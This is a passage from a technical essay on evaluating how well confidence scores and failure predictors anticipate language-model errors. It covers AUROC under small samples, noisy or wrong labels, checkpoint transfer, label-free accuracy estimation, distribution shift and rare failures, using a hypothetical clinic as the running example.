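Jaeger and colleagues address this by using the area under the risk-coverage curve, which also depends on accuracy. In the table, the version with two extra mistakes has the worst area, although its AUROC is higher than the original's.

This changed the result of a published comparison. The paper that introduced ConfidNet reported that ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than softmax with dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. When they scored accuracy and ranking together, softmax with dropout did better on both datasets, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10.

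A joint score has to weight accuracy against ranking. This weighting is easy to calculate from the formula that Traub and colleagues derived for AUGRC, their alternative to the risk-coverage area. For a system with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75, one more percentage point of accuracy improves AUGRC as much as raising AUROC to 0.77. At 97% accuracy, with the same starting AUROC, one more point has the same effect as raising AUROC to 0.84, so a joint comparison of very accurate systems mostly measures accuracy.

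A joint score doesn't isolate the predictor either. In the table, the version that makes one of its mistakes on a different question has by far the best area, although its scores are the same as the original's. Researchers can avoid this problem by freezing the system and comparing only methods that don't change its answers. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some of its methods only score the answer a model has already given, so accuracy is the same for all of them. AUROC then compares these methods fairly, because they share the same labels. A method that samples ten answers and returns the most common one doesn't belong in this comparison, since it may return a different answer. For methods that require retraining, Jaeger and colleagues kept the classifier's architecture and training procedure the same as far as possible,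 so that most of the remaining differences came from the methods themselves.

### Better models leave fewer failures to test on

As models improve, the same test set contains fewer failures. At 70% accuracy, 500 questions give 150 failures, but at 97% they give only 15. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* has a formula for how much this matters. With F failures, S successes and an AUROC of A, the standard error is

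SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (F − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (F × S)}

If failures are the positive class and A is the AUROC, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the chance that two random failures both get higher risk scores than one random success. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the chance that one random failure gets a higher risk score than two random successes. For an AUROC of 0.75, these are 0.60 and 0.64.

| Accuracy on 500 questions | Failures | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
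|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 0.025 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 97% | 15 | 0.074 | 0.61 to 0.89 |

With 15 failures, the clinic can't tell a mediocre predictor from a very good one. Moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 1/15, or 0.067. The clinic would need about 4,200 questions to get the standard error back to 0.025 at 97% accuracy.

The formula is approximate and assumes that the scores follow a particular distribution. Treating successes as the positive class instead would give 0.05 for the more accurate model, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the error at least doubles either way. Two predictors tested on the same questions are somewhat easier to compare than these intervals suggest, because a few unusual failures tend to affect both.

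### One run gives a noisy label

Rerunning a question can change its label even if nothing about the system has changed. If a question's success rate is s, two independent runs give different labels with probability 2s(1 − s), which is 18% when s is 0.9. If all 500 questions had that success rate, a clinic that compared one run of the old version with one run of the new would find about 90 changed labels even if the two versions were identical.

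Repeated runs turn the label into an estimate of the success rate, but a change on a single question is still hard to detect. Suppose an update raises a question's success rate from 0.5 to 0.8. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/10 + 0.16/10), or 0.20, so the rise of 0.30 is only one and a half standard errors.

The noise also limits how high an AUROC any predictor working from the question can reach. Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. A predictor that knew these rates exactly would have an expected AUROC of about 0.74 against the labels from one run, because the system fails on some of the easier questions and succeeds on half of the harder ones. Labelling each question by the majority of ten answers would probably raise the AUROC, but the labels would then describe a system that votes, which doesn't match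 the clinic's system if it runs its model once per question.

Comparing the predictor's scores with the estimated success rates is better. Noise adds s(1 − s)/K to the expected squared difference, where s is the success rate and K is the number of runs. For a success rate of 0.7, this is 0.21 with one run and 0.021 with ten. However, ten runs of 500 questions require as many model answers as one run of 5,000. If failures are rare and the clinic wants a precise AUROC, adding questions is usually better than repeating them, because repeated failures on one question give little information about how the predictor ranks others.

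### Do older models' results predict a stronger model's?

The clinic could save money if results from older models predicted those of new ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this kind of prediction for average accuracy. Average accuracy is easier to predict than individual failure labels, because errors on separate questions can cancel out.

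The study used 19 benchmarks, each with results on every question from at least 84 models. The prediction methods could use all the results for some of these models, called source models. For each of the others, the methods could use the results on only 50 questions and had to estimate accuracy on the whole benchmark. One simple method chose the 50 questions at random and fitted a regression to the source models to predict overall accuracy from the results on those questions.

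In one test, the researchers divided the models at random. In the other, the weaker half of the models were the sources, and the methods had to predict results for the best 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Corrected average of 50 questions | 3.3 | 4.0 |
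| Plain average of 100 questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The regression reduced the error by more than a third for similar models, but for stronger models its error was about three times that of the plain average, which doesn't use other models. More data did little to help. With 200 questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, and the plain average by only 2.0. This is probably because the regression was fitted to weaker models, so its data had no examples of a model solving the questions they all missed.

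The corrected average, a method called augmented inverse propensity weighting, is more relevant to failure prediction because it predicts individual results. It learns from the 50 questions how the new model's success depends on which source models succeeded, then predicts the new model's result on every other question. It uses these predictions to adjust the plain average, while limiting the harm from poor predictions. Averaged over the benchmarks, its advantage over the plain average fell from 30% for similar models to 13% for stronger ones. Since that advantage depends on how good the individual predictions are, the source models' results probably predicted the new model's results less accurately when it was stronger than all of them.

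Zhang and colleagues add that the plain average is better than every other method, even for similar models, if it uses twice as many questions. Their average results support this only for stronger models. For similar models, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100. Old results can therefore save work when the new model resembles the old ones, but the clinic would need some new results to know whether it does.

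### Can confidence keep up with a model's knowledge?

A predictor may still work after an update if it has learned signs of failure that apply to both versions. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* on three open models, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. They gave trivia questions to each model's checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training.

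In such a test, a predictor can do well on a later checkpoint just by recognizing obscure questions, because checkpoints mostly answer the same questions correctly. They learn common facts early and may never learn obscure ones. Wang and colleagues therefore also built "knowledge contrast sets". The set for a pair of checkpoints contains only the questions that exactly one of the two answers correctly. Every question appears once as a success and once as a failure, so a predictor that gives each question the same score for both checkpoints has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

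The researchers compared two main kinds of predictor. The first, self-consistency, is the probability a checkpoint gives to its chosen answer, counting differently worded versions of that answer. The second is a small set of additional weights trained to make a checkpoint output a confidence score from 0 to 9. They trained these weights on early checkpoints and attached them to later ones. For comparison, they also trained such weights directly on the later checkpoints.

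The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA for the later checkpoints.

| Source of the confidence score | Changed questions: Olmo 3 7B | Changed questions: Marin 8B | Changed questions: Olmo 3 32B | All questions, range over the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency copied from an early checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Higher score for whichever checkpoint is later | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
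| Weights trained on early checkpoints | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Self-consistency of the current checkpoint | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Weights trained on the later checkpoints | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.89 to 0.90 |

Confidence scores copied from an early checkpoint still had an AUROC above 0.8 on the full set, although they were computed without any information about the later checkpoints. A clinic that kept its old scores after an update could therefore get a reassuring AUROC without knowing which answers had changed.

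The AUROCs on changed questions should be compared with a baseline higher than 0.5. Later checkpoints are usually the ones that are right, so the checkpoint's age alone has an AUROC of up to 0.78. The weights trained on early checkpoints did clearly better than age alone for Olmo 3 7B, barely better for Marin 8B, and slightly worse for Olmo 3 32B. Self-consistency beat age for all three, probably because the researchers recompute it from each checkpoint's own answers.

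Training on several early checkpoints at once sometimes helped. It raised the AUROC on changed questions from 0.64 to 0.81 for Marin 8B but made almost no difference for the two Olmo models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a predictor trained on a single checkpoint can use signs of failure that work only for that checkpoint. To test this, they trained one set of weights on two checkpoints but replaced the later checkpoint's labels with coin flips. Performance generally collapsed on the later checkpoint but did not drop on the earlier one, so a predictor can work on one version of a model without working on the next.

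Transfer also worked better from an earlier checkpoint to a later one than the reverse. For Olmo 3 7B, weights trained when the model was 10% of the way through its training had an AUROC of 0.87 on all questions for the finished model, close to the 0.89 from weights trained on the finished model. Weights trained on the finished model reached only 0.67 on the 10% checkpoint. The clinic needs transfer from an earlier model to a later one. But this result comes from one model and one training run of the weights, and checkpoints from one model's training are more alike than two models that a supplier trained separately.

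Even up-to-date labels may not help if they come from another subject. Weights trained on trivia performed poorly on biomedical questions, whichever checkpoints they came from, and training on later checkpoints lost most of its advantage.

### Rerun, share or publish?

The only way to get labels for a new version is to run the questions on it again. Zhang and colleagues cite 4,200 hours of GPU time to evaluate one model with 176 billion parameters on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. The clinic's 500 questions would take far less, although 4,200 questions would take over eight times as much GPU time as 500. Rerunning only the questions that the old version got wrong would miss any new mistakes. In the earlier example, where the new version fixes 75 failures and makes 25 new mistakes, those 25 are a quarter of its failures. A random sample of all the questions avoids that bias, and the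 clinic can use it to check its threshold as well as AUROC.

A predictor shared across models needs fewer new labels. One that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models' records worked well for a ninth, Phi-3-Mini. Wang and colleagues tested a shared predictor, built on Qwen3-8B, on their changed questions. It matched the weights trained on the later checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B but fell well behind them for Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B. Qwen3-8B more often got those two models' changed questions wrong, and the researchers conclude that its predictions had depended partly on its own ability to answer correctly. Such a predictor needs replacing as the systems it assesses become more capable than it is. It is a good starting point after a small update, but the clinic would still need fresh labels to test it.

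If developers published results for every question, researchers could share them instead of each rerunning the model. The study by Zhang and colleagues relied on such results, as does the baseline that scores a question by how many other models answer it correctly. With results for two versions, readers can also count how many labels changed, which they can't do from average scores. Developers already have these results when they report a benchmark score, so publishing them takes little extra work. To be useful later, each record should include the model version, prompt, sampling settings, tools and number of runs, along with the full answers in case the grading was wrong. Without those details, readers can't tell which system the labels describe, and outsiders can't rerun a version once its supplier withdraws it.

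## What if the failure labels are wrong or do not exist?

The clinic's exam questions are multiple-choice, so they are easy to grade. Suppose the clinic now wants to predict failures on questions the model answers in its own words. Each failure label then depends on a correctness function that can make mistakes, and those mistakes change how good a failure predictor appears to be. For some questions, nobody knows the right answer.

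### Grading answers in free text

The oldest correctness functions count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, even if other words come in between. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 combines the two, and an answer counts as correct if its F1 reaches a threshold. The table shows four answers to a question whose reference answer is "amoxicillin".

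| Answer | Actually right? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The recommended drug is amoxicillin | yes | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Not amoxicillin | no | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ibuprofen | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the full sentence counts as wrong and "Not amoxicillin" counts as right. A threshold of 0.3 accepts both. Recall doesn't penalize long answers, but it would give a perfect score to a list of twenty drugs that included amoxicillin.

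Other correctness functions compare embeddings of the answer and the reference, which also requires a threshold. A third kind, usually called a judge, is a language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer as input and outputs whether the answer means the same thing as the reference.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven correctness functions on answers from four small language models. For each of 450 of these answers, they also asked four people whether it matched the reference. The large model Qwen2.5-72B and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed with people best. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came next. Some of the other functions agreed with people no better than chance, because a badly chosen threshold gave nearly every answer the same label.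 The best threshold also differed between datasets.

The labelers were told to ignore their own knowledge and compare each answer only with the reference. Their labels are a good test of whether a function detects a match, but not of whether the reference is correct.

Scoring software can also introduce errors. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) examines two popular scoring functions, ROUGE-2, which matches two-word sequences, and BLEU, which matches sequences of up to four words. The standard implementations return zero whenever the answer or the reference is shorter than the longest sequence the function matches. Most references in the paper's datasets have only one or two words, so a correct one-word answer scores zero.

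### What random errors do to AUROC

Suppose the system gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the correctness function gives the wrong label to a random 10% of answers. The function then records 660 successes, of which 630 are real, and 340 failures, of which 270 are real. Let α be the share of recorded successes that are real, here 0.955, and β the share of recorded failures that are real, here 0.794.

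AUROC compares random pairs of one recorded success and one recorded failure. Suppose the predictor's true AUROC is 0.80. There are three kinds of pair:

- In 75.8% of pairs, both labels are correct, and the predictor orders 80% of these pairs correctly.
- In 23.3%, one label is wrong. Both answers are then really right or both really wrong, so the order is a coin flip.
- In the remaining 0.9%, both labels are wrong, and the predictor appears to be right only 20% of the time.

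The total is 0.606 + 0.116 + 0.002, or about 0.72. The same calculation gives a general formula:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(α + β − 1)

In this example the last factor is 0.75, so random errors remove a quarter of the predictor's advantage over chance. Santilli and colleagues derive an equivalent formula, but they call α and β the true positive and true negative rates, which usually mean something else. A reader who took the terms in their usual sense would enter 0.9 for both and get 0.74. The formula from Ielanskyi and colleagues also gives 0.74, because it assumes equal numbers of successes and failures.

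The effect depends heavily on how often the system fails.

| True accuracy | Labels flipped | Recorded failures that are real | A true AUROC of 0.80 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 0.74 |
| 70% | 10% | 79% | 0.72 |
| 97% | 1% | 75% | 0.73 |
| 97% | 10% | 22% | 0.56 |

A grader that is wrong 1% of the time distorts the failure labels for a system with 97% accuracy about as much as a grader that is wrong 10% of the time does for a system with 70% accuracy. A grader that was good enough for last year's model may therefore be too inaccurate for a more accurate model this year.

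Santilli and colleagues write in their main text that AUROC is "unbiased" if the grading errors are unrelated to the predictor's scores. They mean that the errors don't favour any particular predictor. The measured AUROC is still biased in the usual statistical sense, which requires an estimate to be correct on average, because their own appendix shows that it moves towards 0.5. The factor α + β − 1 depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every predictor. If it is positive, the better predictor still has the higher measured AUROC in a large enough sample. For example, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.76 would appear as 0.72 and 0.69.

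The smaller gap is easier to miss in a small sample, so the clinic would need about 1.8 times as many questions (1/0.75²) to detect it as reliably as with perfect labels. The errors in a single set of labels can also favour one predictor by chance. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the AUROC computed from one judge's labels could have a standard deviation of 0.04, about as large as many of the differences between methods. They suggest computing AUROC separately from several judges' labels and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

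Averaging the judges' AUROCs makes the result more stable but can't undo the shift towards 0.5, because every judge's AUROC has that shift. A majority vote on each answer could reduce the shift if the judges make different mistakes.

### When the errors favour one predictor

Grading errors do more harm when they correlate with the predictor's scores. Answer length is the best-documented cause of this correlation. A common confidence score for free text is the product of the answer's token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12. Grades based on ROUGE-L's F1 also fall as answers get longer. A correct but wordy answer therefore tends to get both low confidence and a failure label, and the predictor gets credit for detecting a failure that never happened.

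Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and that half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long. A predictor that uses only length has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the correctness function marks 140 of the 350 long right answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. Long answers then make up 66% of recorded failures but only 38% of recorded successes, and the length predictor's AUROC rises to 0.64. The AUROC of a good predictor that ignores length falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The gap between the two predictors therefore shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06.

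Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They tested eight methods of estimating confidence, and also used the number of tokens or characters in the answer as a score. Length was competitive with the eight methods when the grader compared words or embeddings, but came last when a judge did the grading. The rankings of the probability of the whole answer, the average probability per token and probes on activations also changed considerably depending on the grader.

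To show how easily a researcher could exploit this, Ielanskyi and colleagues chose for each method the correctness function that made it look best. For some of the methods, the table gives the share of tests in which each ranked among the top three.

| Confidence score | Average of several judges | Most favourable correctness function |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 38% | 69% |
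| Average probability per token | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 13% | 33% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Picking the best of several options cannot lower these shares, so some increase was inevitable. But the increases are large, and a researcher could produce them without meaning to mislead anyone, by trying a few correctness functions and reporting the most sensible-looking results.

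The row for length complicates Santilli and colleagues' finding, because length was still in the top three in 31% of tests with several judges. Longer answers are probably wrong more often on some datasets, so a predictor that uses length isn't necessarily exploiting the grader. A researcher can check by reporting length as a baseline under the same labels and choosing the correctness function before seeing any results.

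Using a judge doesn't remove every shared error. If the same language model both grades the answers and gives the confidence scores, it may misread an answer in the same way both times. Santilli and colleagues also suggest that writing style could affect both a judge and a model's stated confidence. A predictor trained on biased labels can also learn the grader's mistakes along with the system's.

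### When the answer key is wrong

A judge that compares answers with a reference will repeat any mistake in the reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious faults in most of them. One asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", and a third reads only "A Tale of Two Cities?". Because these questions were chosen for high disagreement, they don't show how common such faults are, but disagreement between judges is an easy way to find questions that a person should check.

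For programming tasks, researchers can run the code against tests instead of asking a judge, but the tests may be wrong too. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 software-repair problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems (82) had tests that reject correct solutions, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is affected. The audit also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models, so some recorded successes may come from memory.

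The faulty tests distort failure prediction more than the 16% suggests, because they are concentrated among the recorded failures. A predictor trained on the labels may learn to recognize badly written tests, which won't help it predict failures on real repairs.

Expert-written problems can have similar faults. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50.

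A few errors in the answer key can badly distort a test of failure prediction when the system is accurate. Suppose the key is wrong for 10 of the clinic's 500 questions. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, about 7 of its 157 recorded failures are correct answers marked wrong, and a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have one of 0.79. If the model's true accuracy is 97%, about 10 of its 25 recorded failures are correct answers marked wrong, and the same true AUROC appears as 0.68.

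The clinic can estimate α and β by having a doctor check random samples of both recorded successes and recorded failures. Checking only the failures, as OpenAI's audit mostly did by concentrating on problems that models often failed, would find correct answers that the grader rejected but miss wrong answers that it accepted. If the doctor confirms 95 of 100 recorded successes and 79 of 100 recorded failures, α + β − 1 is 0.74, and a measured AUROC of 0.72 implies a true one of about 0.5 + 0.22/0.74, or 0.80. This correction works only if the grader's errors are unrelated to the predictor's scores. If they are related, for instance because the grader tends to reject long answers, the doctor would need to re-grade enough answers for the clinic to compute AUROC from the doctor's labels alone.

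### Estimating accuracy without labels

Sometimes the clinic has plenty of questions but no reference answers. It can still estimate the model's accuracy if it makes an assumption that it can't check without labels.

One method estimates accuracy without labels from how often two models agree. Suppose both models have accuracy a, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. Then they agree only when both are right, which happens with probability a². If they agree on 64% of questions, their accuracy is √0.64, or 80%.

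The estimate is too high if the models share mistakes. Suppose each is again right 80% of the time, but on 10% of questions both give the same wrong answer. Each is also wrong alone on a separate 10%, which leaves 70% where both are right. They agree on those and on the shared mistakes, 80% in total, so the method estimates an accuracy of √0.80, or about 89%. The earlier forecasting study suggests that independence is often a poor assumption.

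Another method, average thresholded confidence, was proposed by Garg and colleagues in 2022. It uses labelled questions to find the confidence threshold at which the share of answers scoring above it equals the model's accuracy. For the ten exam questions with scores from 0.95 down to 0.20, the model got 70% right, so the threshold lies just below the seventh-highest score, 0.60. If 55% of answers to a new set of questions score above that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 55%.

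This assumes that the model is right as often at a given confidence on the new questions as on the old ones. If the new questions are about a disease that the model is confidently wrong about, its accuracy will fall but the estimate won't.

Neither method provides reliable failure labels. On the ten original questions, the threshold mislabels the third and seventh answers as right and the eighth and ninth as wrong. These mistakes cancel out, so the estimated accuracy is still exactly right. The clinic also can't use such labels to test the confidence score that produced them. Every answer above the threshold would count as a success and every answer below it as a failure, so the score would have an AUROC of exactly 1.

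### What happened when researchers withheld the labels

Two studies from 2025 tested how much researchers can learn about a model's performance from unlabelled data. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked whether a user could tell which tasks a model would do well on. They turned rows of tables, such as survey responses and medical records, into text and had four language models estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome for each row. They used the hidden outcomes to compute each model's AUROC on each task.

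The best single indicator was the standard deviation of the model's probabilities, which explained 60.5% of the variation in AUROC across 31 datasets for GPT-4o and 27.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model gives almost the same probability to everyone, its predictions probably reflect nothing useful in the data. Asking the model to rate its own skill from a description of the task worked less well for GPT-4o and not at all for the smaller models. Average confidence was a strong indicator for GPT-4o but much weaker for the others.

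Ren and colleagues then added 285 tasks by asking the models to predict other columns of the same tables. GPT-4o-mini had an average AUROC of 0.84 on tasks where its probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 on all tasks. However, this cutoff would reject some good predictions, because even perfect predictions, all 0 or 1, have a standard deviation below 0.4 if fewer than 20% of people have the outcome. A clinic that screens for rare diseases would need a lower cutoff.

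The extra tasks also showed that success on one question only weakly predicts success on another from the same table. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. The clinic therefore can't assume that a model that predicts blood pressure well from its records will also predict readmission well.

In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) studied a problem closer to failure prediction. They wanted to rank places or subjects by a classifier's accuracy on each, using labels from only one of them. For example, they used an offensive-tweet classifier's record in one US city to build a predictor of its errors, then counted the predicted errors in other cities. They compared the resulting ranking with the true one by rank correlation.

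| Method of estimating accuracy | Tweets from 15 cities | Amazon reviews in 15 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence of GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Error predictor: regression on words | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Error predictor: Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Error predictor: Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |

Gemma was the best error predictor on tweets but useless on reviews, so a good result on one dataset doesn't justify using the same method on another. Rammouz and colleagues attribute the weaker results on reviews mainly to the small differences between categories. The classifiers' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points on reviews, against 2.8 for the cities, so a small error in an estimate could change the ranking. When the researchers artificially widened the differences, the rankings improved.

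The error predictors were much better at ranking cities than at identifying individual errors. The classifiers were right on about 81% of tweets, so always predicting success would be about 81% accurate. The most accurate error predictor was 82.5% accurate. Mistakes about individual tweets can cancel out in a city's total, as in the threshold example. The clinic could use such a method to decide which department's questions to label first, but would still need those labels to decide which answers to trust.

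### One hundred open conjectures

Unsolved mathematics problems have no answer key, but a correct solution can still be recognized once somebody finds it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used such problems to test how well OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could predict its own success. The researchers asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies calculus to curved spaces, and to include only those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. They asked for half to be little known and half moderately well known. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success on August 12, 2026, then worked on them until September 1 using web searches, computation and several copies of itself in parallel.

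Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 of the 100 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts. The model had found two of these solutions while preparing the list, and the other six were in published work. The list still described five of the eight problems as open. The other five excluded problems were badly posed. Three didn't make a clear claim that could be true or false. The remaining two left out a condition of the original problem, and the model's solutions relied on the omission. One allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the equation in the conjecture true of every function, so a counterexample was easy to find.

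To check the solutions, the researchers had them written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original conjecture, so one language model translated each formal statement back into English and another compared the translation with the source. This caught errors in two early drafts. But all 13 formal statements passed in the end, including the two with the missing conditions, so the check doesn't reliably detect a badly copied problem.

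Lean's library also lacks much of the geometry these proofs need, so the researchers entered some results as assumptions. The abstract mentions this for "a couple of questions", but the appendix describes such assumptions for eight of the nine solutions counted as successes. The four results that needed no geometric assumptions are all among the excluded results. Many of the assumptions are established theorems, so using them doesn't suggest that the proofs are wrong, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each one applies.

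The model solved 9 of the 87 remaining problems, or 10.3%, although its average forecast was 61.7%. The table groups the problems by forecast.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The predictions ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70.

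Some of the overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems. A forecaster that looks for problems it expects to solve will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated, so its forecasts might be less inflated on problems that someone else picked. The study also can't show how the model would rank problems it gives itself less than a 50% chance of solving.

The failure labels are less certain than the success labels. A failure means only that the model had found no solution by September 1, and other people's work resolved three of the 78 failures after the forecasts. The paper doesn't specify how much effort the model put into each problem. If it worked harder on those it thought promising, its forecasts would have helped cause the successes they predicted.

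The nine successes are also weaker evidence for the ranking than nine independent ones would be, because two of the solved problems shared one argument and three shared another. When the researchers allowed for such groups in the 92 problems still open when the forecasts were made, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). AUROC on those 92 problems also depends on how the two badly copied problems are scored. It is 0.660 if the model's answers to them count as successes and 0.718 if they count as failures.

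## Which failures does a fixed dataset leave out?

Even if every label is correct and up to date, a dataset can test a failure predictor only on the inputs it contains. The 100 open conjectures, for instance, include only problems that the model chose. The clinic's 500 exam questions leave out some kinds of question that doctors will ask, questions that nobody could grade, questions that people will ask only because they have a predictor, and failures too rare to turn up in 500 tries.

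### Inputs unlike those collected

Suppose the clinic's questions are either easy or hard, and the model gets 2% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong. The predictor separates easy questions from hard ones but makes no finer distinction, so it gives every easy question a score of 0.98 and every hard one 0.60.

If 200 of 1,000 questions are hard, the model makes 16 mistakes on easy questions and 80 on hard ones. Of its 904 right answers, 784 (86.7%) are to easy questions, and of its 96 mistakes, 80 (83.3%) are on hard ones. When a predictor gives only two scores, AUROC is the average of these two shares, here 0.85. The table shows the same calculation for other mixes of easy and hard questions.

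| Share of hard questions | Model's accuracy | AUROC | Coverage if the clinic accepts only easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.6% | 0.58 | 99% |
| 20% | 90.4% | 0.85 | 80% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 0.79 | 50% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 0.50 | 0% |

The model and the predictor are the same in every row, and the scores are always perfectly calibrated. Wherever there are easy questions, accepting only those gives a selective risk of 2%. Only the mixture of easy and hard questions changes, but AUROC ranges from chance to 0.85. A predictor that scored 0.85 on a general exam would not help a specialist clinic that receives only hard questions. A clinic with almost no hard questions would measure an AUROC of 0.58 and might discard a predictor that could be useful elsewhere.

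In this example, the dataset at least contains both groups. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 questions concern a drug approved after the model's training ended. They look easy, so the predictor scores them at 0.98, but the model gets 70% of them wrong. The other 900 are 700 easy questions and 200 hard ones, so the clinic accepts 800 answers, of which 14 + 70 = 84 are wrong. The selective risk is 10.5% instead of the expected 2%, and no one could have discovered this from the old dataset.

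Researchers can look for this problem by testing on inputs from another source. PredictaBoard's assessors got worse on unfamiliar reasoning questions. FD-Shifts tested image classifiers on new subclasses, corrupted images and new classes. Such tests cover only the changes their designers thought of.

### Rare failures

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

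(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it limits how common a side effect could be if no patient in a trial had it.

Suppose the clinic's model recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 questions. If the clinic handles 100,000 questions a year, it should expect about ten dangerous doses. A test of 500 questions has only a 5% chance of including such a failure. If it includes none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 60 times the true rate. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the clinic would need 30,000 questions without a dangerous dose. Its model would have only a 5% chance of passing that test, and a model ten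 times safer would have a 74% chance.

The rule also applies to subgroups, with n as the number of trials in the subgroup. If 50 of the 500 questions concern children and the model gets them all right, its failure rate on such questions could still be 6%.

Testing a predictor of rare failures takes even more data. If the system failed on one question in 10,000, the clinic would need about 1.5 million questions to collect the 150 failures that 500 questions provide at 70% accuracy.

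Rare failures may follow a pattern. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) took problems from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, somebody juggles a number of balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes on this problem came from versions where the fraction was 2/7. A benchmark with a single version of the problem would probably miss this weakness, but a predictor given this information could catch most of the failures. The pattern may be weaker elsewhere, because the study took a majority vote over many answers, which removes random mistakes, and left out problems with too few failures to study.

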